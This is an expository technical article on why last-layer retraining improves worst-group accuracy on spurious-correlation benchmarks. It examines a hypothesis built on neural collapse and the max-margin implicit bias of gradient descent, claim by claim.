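# Neural Collapse and Implicit Bias as Explanations for Why Last-Layer Retraining Improves Robustness

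## Spurious correlations and last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining is a method for correcting a trained neural network that relies on misleading cues. The engineer freezes every layer except the last, which is replaced with a new one fitted to data held back from the original training. This takes little compute, and on standard benchmarks it often greatly improves accuracy on the examples where the misleading cue points to the wrong answer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains mainly to a better balance of groups in the retraining data. They also proposed, tested and rejected an explanation that combines two results from the theory of deep learning. The first is neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal representations of each class to converge to a single point late in training. The second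 is the implicit bias of gradient descent, its slow drift toward the classifier that leaves the widest gap between classes.

### Features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A neural network for classification has two parts. The first, by far the larger, turns an input $x$ (a photograph, say) into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the *features*. The second is the *last layer*, which is linear. For each class $k$ it computes a score

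$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, $\phi(x)$ has 2,048 entries. Ordinary training adjusts both parts together to minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights in the network, and $\ell$ measures how far the prediction for $x_i$ is from the label $y_i$. This procedure is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Because the average weights every example equally, a cue that works for 95% of the examples greatly lowers the loss even if it fails on the rest.

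One example is the Waterbirds benchmark, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The bird is the *core feature*, the cue that defines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. The 4,795 training images fall into four *groups*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature.

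| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the *majority groups*, and the other two are the *minority groups*. The *group ratio*, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, is 240 to 4,555, or about 0.05. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly but get every minority image wrong. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest test accuracy of any group.

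Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, with the test groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% in the worst group, where random guessing between the two classes would give 50%. The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its low worst-group accuracy therefore came from poor generalization to new minority examples, not from a failure to fit those in the training set.

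### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on last-layer retraining comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the size of every group in all four.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Smallest training group | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | ResNet-50 |
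| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender of the person | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or neutral comment | Mention of a group identity such as a religion or race | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity, of 269,038 comments | BERT |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with a negation, of 206,175 sentence pairs | BERT |

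The ResNet-50 is pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and BERT, a language network, is pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. ERM on the benchmark then adjusts all of each network's weights.

The datasets differ in ways that matter for any explanation. Three of the four benchmarks have unbalanced classes as well as unbalanced groups: 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, 15% of the CelebA images show blond people, and 11% of the CivilComments examples are toxic. Only MultiNLI has classes of equal size. In CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that ERM does worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, although this is not the smallest group, since fewer toxic comments mention none. A network that took identity words as a sign of toxicity should do well on that group, so the rarity of the toxic class seems the likelier cause of the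 low accuracy. This makes CivilComments a less clean case of a spurious correlation than Waterbirds.

The Waterbirds validation set (the data set aside for tuning) does not follow the training distribution. It has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The group ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 in training. Anyone who retrains the last layer on this validation data is using balanced backgrounds within each class, even without deliberately rebalancing them.

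### Deep feature reweighting

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023, drew attention to the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) started from the idea that an ERM network learns the core features but its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. If so, learning new last-layer weights on the same features should be enough to make the network robust. They used the following procedure.

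1. They trained the network on the full, unbalanced training set by ERM, with no reweighting and no early stopping.
2. They discarded the last layer, computed the features of every validation example once, and rescaled each feature to mean zero and unit variance.
3. From the validation set they drew a group-balanced subset, keeping every example of the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each other group. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
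4. On that subset they fitted a new last layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. They repeated the draw and the fit ten times, each time with a different random subset, and averaged the ten sets of weights.

With two classes coded as $y_i = \pm 1$ and rescaled features $z_i$, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{w,b} \; \|w\|_1 + C \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right)$$

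where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues wanted this because on Waterbirds the last layer has 2,048 features to choose from and only about 500 examples to learn from. To set $C$ they fitted on one half of the validation set, compared seven values by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole.

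The results below are means over five runs, in percent.

| Benchmark | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The gain on CelebA is more than 41 points, while average accuracy falls by four points. The strongest competitor at the time was group distributionally robust optimization, which trains the entire network to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It reached 91.4, 88.9, 77.7 and 69.9 on the four benchmarks in the same order, so DFR was slightly ahead on two and behind on two. But the competitor needs group labels for every training example, whereas DFR needs them only for the validation set.

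The ERM figures vary widely. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0. A tenfold increase in weight decay (a penalty on large weights during ERM) lowered the figure to 24.1, yet DFR on that same network still reached 88.0. The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the starting network was tuned, while the accuracy after retraining varies much less.

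Some of DFR's final accuracy depends on how the last layer is fit. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85%, and averaging three fits gave 88.6%. Without the L1 penalty, accuracy fell to 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. The implicit bias explanation concerns gradient descent with no explicit penalty. DFR as published is a different procedure, but it keeps most of its gain without the penalty.

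The effect of the balancing method is harder to judge. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried keeping all the validation data and sampling equally often from each group, but reached only 67.7 on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues later got 87.0 with the same kind of sampling and 88.1 with a balanced subset. The two teams trained the last layer with different optimizer settings, which probably explain part of the gap Kirichenko and colleagues found between sampling and discarding data.

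The data DFR uses for retraining are both group-balanced and new to the network. To separate the two effects, Kirichenko and colleagues ran DFR on group-balanced subsets of the *training* data, which the network had already fitted. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. These figures are all higher than ERM's, so balance helped by itself, though on CivilComments it produced little of the gain that DFR achieves with validation data. DFR on validation data was more accurate on all four datasets, so using data the network had not been trained on helped further. On CelebA, this further gain cannot come from having more data, since the balanced validation subset has only 182 images per group and the balanced training subset has 1,387.

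### Gains without group balance

Group labels are expensive, and often nobody knows in advance what the groups are, so LaBonte and colleagues tested how much of DFR's success would remain without them. In one experiment they started with a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group's examples with others of the same class. For CelebA the balanced set had 92 images from each of the four groups. With a quarter of the worst-group data, it had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, and the non-blond half was unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.7% with all 92 blond men to 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with two or three, which is still well above the 44.1% of their ordinary ERM network. On CivilComments it barely changed, from 76.1% with all the worst-group data to 75.3% with a fortieth of it, compared with 63.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds it fell from 90.4% to 53.5%, below ERM's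 72.4%, though by that point the set had almost no minority images.

Every set in that experiment had balanced classes, whether or not its groups were balanced. To measure the effect of class balancing, LaBonte and colleagues retrained last layers on half of the ordinary validation set, with and without balanced classes. They balanced classes by drawing a class at random with equal probability, then an example from that class. This leaves the group proportions within each class unchanged. They also ran their own version of DFR, with a fixed L2 penalty (on squared weights) instead of the L1 penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the first two columns use no balancing at either stage.

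| Benchmark | ERM | Retrained, no balancing | ERM unbalanced, retraining class-balanced | DFR, their version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4 | 87.5 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 44.1 | 45.4 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.8 | 54.7 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Without any balancing, retraining on new data clearly helped only on Waterbirds, where backgrounds are already evenly split within each class of the validation set. On CelebA the change was within the noise, and on the two language tasks accuracy fell. Balancing the classes produced large gains on CelebA and CivilComments but made no difference on MultiNLI, whose classes were already equal. Retraining "without group balance" can therefore still involve class balancing, and Hill and colleagues later argued that class balancing works here by indirectly evening out the groups.

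The puzzle comes from an experiment that used no validation data. LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, trained the network by ERM on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%. Both stages were class-balanced but not group-balanced. Because the split was random, the 5% had the same group imbalance as the rest, apart from chance. The baseline was class-balanced ERM on the entire training set, so both methods used the same data, labels and kind of balancing. The researchers tuned no settings, so group labels did not affect model selection either. They called the improvement over the baseline a "free lunch".

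They report the results in two tables that disagree, although the captions link both to the same figure. One table gives results for the 5% split, and the other gives the best result over four splits. They also report results for a control in which they retrained the last layer, again with class balancing, on the training data that the network had already fitted.

| Benchmark | Class-balanced ERM, all training data | Retrained on held-out 5% | Retrained on held-out data, best of four splits | Retrained on data already used |
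|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 71.0 |
| CelebA | 66.3 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 66.9 |
| CivilComments | 60.2 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 61.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 | 64.4 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

On three benchmarks, the best-of-four result is lower than one of the four results it should have been chosen from, so the two columns probably come from different runs. The discrepancy matters most for Waterbirds, where one column shows a gain of almost five points and the other shows none. A random 5% of that training set contains about three images of waterbirds on land, and it would be odd if retraining on three images reliably improved accuracy on that group. CelebA gains seven or eight points in either column, with standard deviations of two to three points over three runs. CivilComments gains 18 to 20 points, far more than the variation between runs, and MultiNLI loses a few points. When LaBonte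 and colleagues added half of the validation set to the pool before splitting, the results were similar, with gains of one point on Waterbirds, four on CelebA and 19 on CivilComments, and a loss of almost four on MultiNLI. The "free lunch" is therefore very large on CivilComments, moderate on CelebA, doubtful on Waterbirds and absent on MultiNLI.

LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the failure on MultiNLI occurs because ERM still needs more data there, so giving up 5% of the training set hurts the features. Their validation experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In that experiment, the network kept its entire training set and the last layer had over 41,000 new examples, but worst-group accuracy still dropped from 67.4 to 64.7.

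The positive results were strange because nothing in the setup seems to favor them. The network trains on less data than before, and the last layer learns from examples in which the background, the gender or the identity word is just as misleading. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar first described the experiment in a 2023 workshop paper, *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, which called the result "surprising and unexplained". The longer paper left the explanation to future work. The control narrows the possible explanations somewhat, since the same class-balanced refit gained almost nothing when it used examples the network had already fitted, but gained a great deal on CelebA and CivilComments when it used new ones. This suggests that the features of training examples differ in some way from those of new examples.

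## The proposed explanation, claim by claim

Neural collapse would produce such a difference. Hill and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the "free lunch" experiments, suggested that ERM squeezes together the features of training examples but not of new examples, so gradient descent on the new features would find a better classifier. Their hypothesis contains five claims.

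1. During ERM training, the features of the training examples in each class collapse to the class mean.
2. Majority groups dominate those means, so the ERM classifier is biased toward the spurious feature.
3. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, because the network never trained on them.
4. Gradient descent on the held-out features approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the separating hyperplane whose distance to the nearest training point is largest.
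5. The maximum-margin classifier resists the spurious feature.

Most of these claims come from earlier theory. Hill and colleagues take claim 1 from Papyan, Han and Donoho, who described neural collapse in 2020, and claim 3 from Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, who argued in 2022 that collapse happens only on the training set. Claim 4 rests on theorems about logistic regression by Soudry and co-authors and by Ji and Telgarsky. For claim 5, Hill and colleagues cite Chaudhuri and co-authors, who proved that under certain conditions the maximum-margin classifier approaches the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Claim 2, which connects the theory of collapse to spurious features, has no citation.

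### Publication history

The hypothesis first appeared in a paper by Hill and colleagues for the Workshop on Spurious Correlations and Shortcut Learning at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. By then they had already tested and rejected it, so they never endorsed it in print. They posted the paper as a preprint on 1 December 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. Zhang (2025), one of Hill's three co-authors, also called the hypothesis the group's "initial assumption" in a Georgia Tech master's thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, and gave the same reasons for dropping it.

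The workshop paper measured collapse and margins in ResNet-18 and BERT-Tiny. The journal version tests the hypothesis on larger networks, ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, and adds a Swin Transformer, an image network with a different architecture from ResNet.

The wording of claim 5 also became more cautious. In the workshop paper, Hill and colleagues expected retraining to produce "a robust maximum-margin classifier", but in the journal paper they wrote only that such a classifier might have better robustness guarantees. The workshop paper notes that the theorem by Chaudhuri and co-authors applies to subsampled data, meaning data thinned to even out its classes or groups. The held-out sets in the "free lunch" experiments kept their group imbalance, so the theorem did not directly cover the case the hypothesis was supposed to explain.

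Hill and colleagues word their conclusion more strongly in some parts of the journal version than in others. They write in the abstract that their investigation "does not support" the hypothesis, in the discussion that they rejected it, and in the survey of related work that they disproved it. The explanation needs all five claims, so it fails if any one of them is false, but the other four could still be true.

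### A worked example in two dimensions

A dataset with only four distinct points can show how the claims are supposed to work together. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) used it in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* as the simplest case with the same group structure as Waterbirds. Each example has one noiseless core feature and one noiseless spurious feature. The core feature is $+1$ for landbirds and $-1$ for waterbirds, and the spurious feature is $+1.5$ for a land background and $-1.5$ for a water background. With the Waterbirds training counts, the data are as follows.

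| Group | Features (core, spurious) | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | $(1, 1.5)$ | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | $(1, -1.5)$ | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | $(-1, 1.5)$ | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | $(-1, -1.5)$ | 1,057 |

The average spurious value among landbirds is

$$\frac{3498 \times 1.5 - 184 \times 1.5}{3682} \approx 1.35$$

so the landbird mean is about $(1, 1.35)$. The same calculation puts the waterbird mean at about $(-1, -1.35)$. Both means lie close to the majority group of their class.

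Suppose that claim 1 holds and every training example moves to its class mean. The last layer now has only two distinct points to separate, and the maximum-margin boundary between two points is the line halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The weights therefore point along $(1, 1.35)$, and a positive score means "landbird". This classifier labels every training example correctly, including the minority examples, because they have moved to the means too. But by claim 3, a new landbird on water still has the features $(1, -1.5)$. Its score is

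$$1 \times 1 + 1.35 \times (-1.5) \approx -1.03$$

so the classifier calls it a waterbird. It makes the opposite mistake on new waterbirds on land. Training accuracy is 100% and worst-group accuracy is zero, an extreme version of what Sagawa and colleagues found when they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

Next, retrain the last layer on held-out examples at the original four points. If claim 4 holds, gradient descent approaches the weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ and offset $b$ that solve

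$$\min_{w,b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for landbirds and $-1$ for waterbirds. The two landbird points require $w_1 + b \ge 1 + 1.5|w_2|$, and the two waterbird points require $w_1 - b \ge 1 + 1.5|w_2|$. Adding these gives $w_1 \ge 1 + 1.5|w_2|$, so the smallest possible weights are $(1, 0)$, with $b = 0$. The classifier ignores the background and gets all four groups right, which is what claim 5 promises.

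The number of examples in each group doesn't affect this solution. A thousand copies of a point impose the same constraint as one, so the answer is $(1, 0)$ whether the held-out set is balanced or has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. The hypothesis therefore looked like a good answer to the "free lunch" puzzle, because it meant retraining could help even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. In the example, both stages use the same rule for choosing a classifier and the same group proportions, so the results differ only because the training features have collapsed.

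The collapse has to be strong, though not complete, to produce the bias. If every training example moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its class mean, the landbirds on water end up at $(1, -1.5 + 2.85\alpha)$. As long as $\alpha$ is below about 0.53, the spurious values of the two classes still overlap, and the maximum-margin weights stay at $(1, 0)$. Above that, the weights tilt to $(1, 2.85\alpha - 1.5)$, and new minority examples are misclassified once $\alpha$ passes 0.76. By then the variance within each class has dropped by about 94%.

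The example also depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If its values were $\pm 1$, the same counts would give class means of about $(1, 0.90)$ and $(-1, -0.90)$, and a new landbird on water would score $+0.10$ and be classified correctly. Claim 2 therefore requires both dominant majority groups and a spurious feature that is large relative to the core feature. Another assumption is that the features collapse to the average of their starting positions. In a real network, the class means move during training, possibly in a direction that reduces the role of the background.

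### How the claims depend on one another

Claims 1 and 2 are meant to explain why ERM does badly on minority groups, and claims 3, 4 and 5 why retraining does better. The second explanation also depends on claim 1. Without it, the last layer learns by gradient descent from uncollapsed features in ERM as well as in retraining, so any implicit bias toward the maximum-margin classifier already acts during ERM. If that classifier is robust to the spurious feature, ERM should benefit too, and there is no evident reason for retraining on similar data to give a different result.

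The two stages also differed in other ways in the experiments by Hill and colleagues. ERM updated all the layers at once, using AdamW with a small weight decay, whereas retraining updated only the last layer, using stochastic gradient descent without any penalty. These differences might affect robustness, but that explanation would not involve neural collapse.

If claim 3 were false, and held-out features collapsed to the same means, retraining would fit the same two points as ERM and produce the same biased classifier. In a control that resembles this case, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on data the network had already fitted, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed, as the hypothesis would predict.

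Another control fits the proposed explanation less well. Kirichenko and colleagues greatly raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by retraining on group-balanced subsets of the training data. This would be impossible under complete collapse, because every blond person in the training set would have the same features and it would make no difference which of their images went into the retraining set. The training features in those networks must still have contained some usable differences between groups.

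Claims 4 and 5 are useful only together, because retraining has to end near the maximum-margin classifier and that classifier must not rely on the background. The four-point dataset shows how retraining could stop far from that classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that in the early steps, when the loss is about the same on every example, gradient descent moves along the average of $y_i x_i$. With the Waterbirds counts and a spurious value of 1.5, that average is about $(1, 1.35)$, which is exactly the direction of the biased classifier on collapsed features. After that, training moves the weights toward $(1, 0)$ only slowly.

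This result also weakens the case for claim 1. Gradient descent that stops early can produce a classifier that relies on the spurious feature even if no features have collapsed, so the bias of an ERM network is not evidence of collapse. The result is also a problem for retraining, which begins with the same kind of step if the held-out set has the same group proportions.

### What each claim predicts

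Hill and colleagues stated two predictions. If collapse helps bias the ERM classifier, it should appear within the usual amount of training. Their default was 100 passes through the data on Waterbirds and 20 on each of the other benchmarks. If retraining works by widening the margin, groups whose nearest held-out examples lie further from the boundary should have higher test accuracy. The table also lists the predictions that follow from the other claims. It uses NC1, which measures the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means. NC1 goes to zero under collapse.

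| Claim | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training features collapse | NC1 on the training set approaches zero before training normally stops | NC1 levels off well above zero, or falls only much later |
| 2. Majority groups bias the classifier through the means | Collapsed networks fail on new minority examples when the training groups are unbalanced, and do better when they are balanced | Collapsed networks are robust despite unbalanced groups |
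| 3. Held-out features do not collapse | After ERM, NC1 is much higher on held-out data than on training data | NC1 approaches zero on held-out data too |
| 4. Retraining approaches the maximum margin | By the end of retraining, the weights point almost the same way as the maximum-margin weights | The two directions still differ clearly |
| 5. The maximum-margin classifier is robust | A maximum-margin classifier on held-out features has high worst-group accuracy, even with unbalanced groups | Its worst-group accuracy is no better than that of ERM |

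Claim 3 could be true without supporting the hypothesis. If NC1 is high on both sets, the held-out features have not collapsed, but neither have the training features. The explanation holds only if NC1 is much higher on the held-out set than on the training set.

Claim 2 concerns only networks that have collapsed, so a biased network without collapse would not refute it. Such a network would show that ERM can become biased in some other way, and claim 2 would explain nothing about that network.

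The predicted link between margins and accuracy is also a rather indirect test of claim 5. Test accuracy could differ between groups for many reasons, including how noisy their features are. The comparison also uses the classifier that retraining produces, which may be far from the maximum-margin one. Fitting a maximum-margin classifier directly to the held-out features and measuring its worst-group accuracy would separate claim 5 from claim 4.

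Together, claims 4 and 5 also predict that the proportions of the retraining data should hardly matter, provided that every group is represented. Results from 2023 already made this doubtful. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained on held-out CelebA images, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy by more than 25 points. Balancing changed only how often they drew each image, so the maximum-margin classifier was the same with and without it, and retraining cannot have reached that classifier both times. The comparison is not a clean test of claim 4, because they used a penalty on large weights, which makes the solution depend on how often each image appears. Hill and colleagues retrained without the penalty, so their experiments come closer to the conditions of the theorem.

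## What neural collapse is and when it is proved to occur

Claim 1 of the hypothesis, that training features collapse to their class means, comes from experiments on image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training set. They called this period the *terminal phase of training*. The networks minimized cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss stays above zero even when every prediction is right, so the weights keep changing. During the terminal phase, the features and the last layer settled into a simple geometric arrangement.

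### The four properties

Suppose there are $K$ classes. Let $h_{k,i}$ be the features of the $i$-th training example in class $k$, $\mu_k$ the mean of the features in that class, $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes, and $w_k$ the last layer's weight vector for class $k$. Neural collapse consists of four properties.

1. The features of each class converge to the class mean, so $h_{k,i} \to \mu_k$.
2. The centered means $\mu_k - \mu_G$ become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest that $K$ vectors can all share.
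3. Each weight vector $w_k$ lines up with the centered mean of its class.
4. The network assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

The usual measure of the first property, NC1, compares two covariance matrices. $\Sigma_W$ averages $(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top$ over all training examples, and $\Sigma_B$ averages $(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$ over the classes. Then

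$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that $\Sigma_B$ lacks. With two classes and $\mu_G$ halfway between their means, this reduces to $2\sigma^2/D^2$. Here $D$ is the distance between the two means and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within classes along the line that joins them. Spread at right angles to that line doesn't count.

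NC1 can therefore be low even when minority groups are far from their class means. The four-point dataset in the worked example has an NC1 of only about 0.05 before any collapse, because minority images are 5% of the data and add little to the average variance.

The second property describes a *simplex equiangular tight frame*. Up to rotation and scaling, its vectors are the columns of

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

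where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Each column has length 1, and the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. No wider arrangement exists. If $K$ unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$, and since this cannot be negative, $c$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$.

For $K=2$ the columns are $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which point in opposite directions. For $K=3$ they are $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$ and the two other orderings of these entries. The cosine between any two is $-0.5$, so the angle between them is 120 degrees. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the cosine is $-0.001$, so the means are almost at right angles.

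Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments have two classes each. Two class means always lie on opposite sides of their midpoint, whatever the network has learned, so the second property holds automatically on these benchmarks. It can fail only on MultiNLI, which has three classes.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the other two, provided that the last layer either minimizes the squared error or maximizes the margin on the collapsed features. With two classes, the boundary is then the line halfway between the two means, as in the worked example. Claim 1 of the hypothesis requires only the first property.

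### The original experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. Their seven datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10 (small photographs), and ImageNet. They discarded data where needed so that every class within a dataset had the same number of training images, which left 5,000 per class for MNIST and 600 for ImageNet.

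Training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, and lasted 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. In all 21 combinations of dataset and network family, NC1 kept falling well into the terminal phase. The other three properties also came closer to holding.

Test accuracy changed little between the first pass with no training errors and the last pass, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, it fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet and from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet. The experiments included no text, no classes of unequal size and no deliberately added spurious feature, so they give little direct evidence about the benchmarks on which retraining helps.

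### Why collapse is optimal when features are free

Most theoretical explanations start from the *unconstrained features model*, which Mixon and colleagues introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). The model drops every layer of the network except the last and treats the features of each training example as free variables, which the optimizer can place anywhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version with cross-entropy and weight decay. Leaving out the offsets $b_k$, the problem is

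$$\min_{W,H}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,i} \ell(W h_{k,i}, k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{k,i}\|h_{k,i}\|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $W$ holds the weight vectors and $H$ holds the features. A sketch of why the solution is a simplex takes three steps.

The first step is to hold the weights fixed and consider one example. Its features appear in only two terms, its own loss and penalty, so the minimization problem is the same for every example with the same label. The penalty makes that problem strictly convex, so it has a single solution, and all examples of a class end up at the same point. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) use the same reasoning in *Imbalance Trouble* for a closely related maximum-margin problem.

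Next, suppose a weight vector $w$ and a feature vector $h$ must produce a score $w \cdot h = s$. The penalty $\|w\|^2 + \|h\|^2$ equals $\|w-h\|^2 + 2s$, so it is smallest when $w = h$. If the two vectors are penalized unequally, they differ in length but still point the same way, which is the third property.

The last step shows that the classes spread out evenly. Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ changes all of an example's scores equally, which leaves the loss unchanged. A shared component therefore only adds to the penalty, so the weight vectors sum to zero at the optimum. Cross-entropy is convex and symmetric across classes, so for a given total penalty an even spread gives the lowest average loss. The weight vectors then have equal lengths, equal pairwise angles and a sum of zero, so they form a simplex.

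With two classes, the loss depends only on the component of $h$ along $w_1 - w_2$. If a component orthogonal to this direction encodes a spurious feature, such as the background, it increases the penalty without reducing the loss, so the optimum has no such component. Landbirds on land and landbirds on water share a label, so they have the same $h$ at the optimum, whatever the size of each group.

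Zhu and colleagues proved that when classes are equal in size and there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes, every global minimum is a simplex. If there are more feature dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima. Every other stationary point then has a downhill direction, so gradient descent from a random start can approach one but almost surely escapes it.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021) reached the same simplex in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* by limiting the average squared length of the features and weights instead of penalizing it. They also found that collapse does not emerge if the limit on the features uses a norm other than the Euclidean one. The result therefore depends on the choice of norm, which they justify only heuristically.

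### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the inputs. Its optimum can be rotated without changing the loss, so the line between the two class points has no preferred direction. It could follow the difference between birds or between backgrounds. The model therefore supports claim 1 of the hypothesis but provides no evidence for claim 2, that majority groups pull the class means toward the spurious feature.

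The model also has no rule for turning a new image into features, so it makes no prediction about held-out data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran studied collapse on test data separately in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). The theorem about escaping stationary points does not bound the number of passes through the data a real network would need.

The model also simplifies weight decay by penalizing the features directly, whereas in practice weight decay acts on the weights of every layer. Zhu and colleagues reply that small weights and bounded inputs keep the features small too, and that a ResNet-18 collapsed in much the same way under both kinds of penalty. They defend treating the features as free variables because very large networks can fit almost any function. In their experiments, such networks collapsed even on randomly assigned labels.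 Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022), also take the random-label result as evidence that the free-feature assumption is reasonable during training.

The random-label result is good evidence that a large network can move its training features almost anywhere. A network that collapses on random labels has learned no core feature, so collapse is weak evidence that a network has learned one.

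### Proofs for whole networks

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) object that optimizing free features is far from equivalent to training a network on data. In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, they give the first proof that the first property occurs in a deep network trained end to end with gradient descent. At least the last two layers of their networks are linear, and the proof uses the last two weight matrices, $W_{L-1}$ and $W_L$.

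When the network fits the training labels closely, its outputs for examples in the same class are nearly equal. The features just before the last layer could still differ, but only in directions that $W_L$ maps to zero. Weight decay balances the last two weight matrices, meaning that $W_L^\top W_L$ is close to $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$. The outputs of $W_{L-1}$ then lie almost entirely in directions that affect the outputs of $W_L$, so features within a class can differ very little.

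For the proof to hold, the first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples (162,770 for CelebA), and from the second layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before it. The proof also requires squared-error loss, smooth activation functions and specially chosen starting weights. For the second and third properties, Jacot and colleagues also require that training comes close to a global optimum or remains stable at a large learning rate. The theorem does not cover ResNet-50 or BERT because they have only one linear layer at the end.

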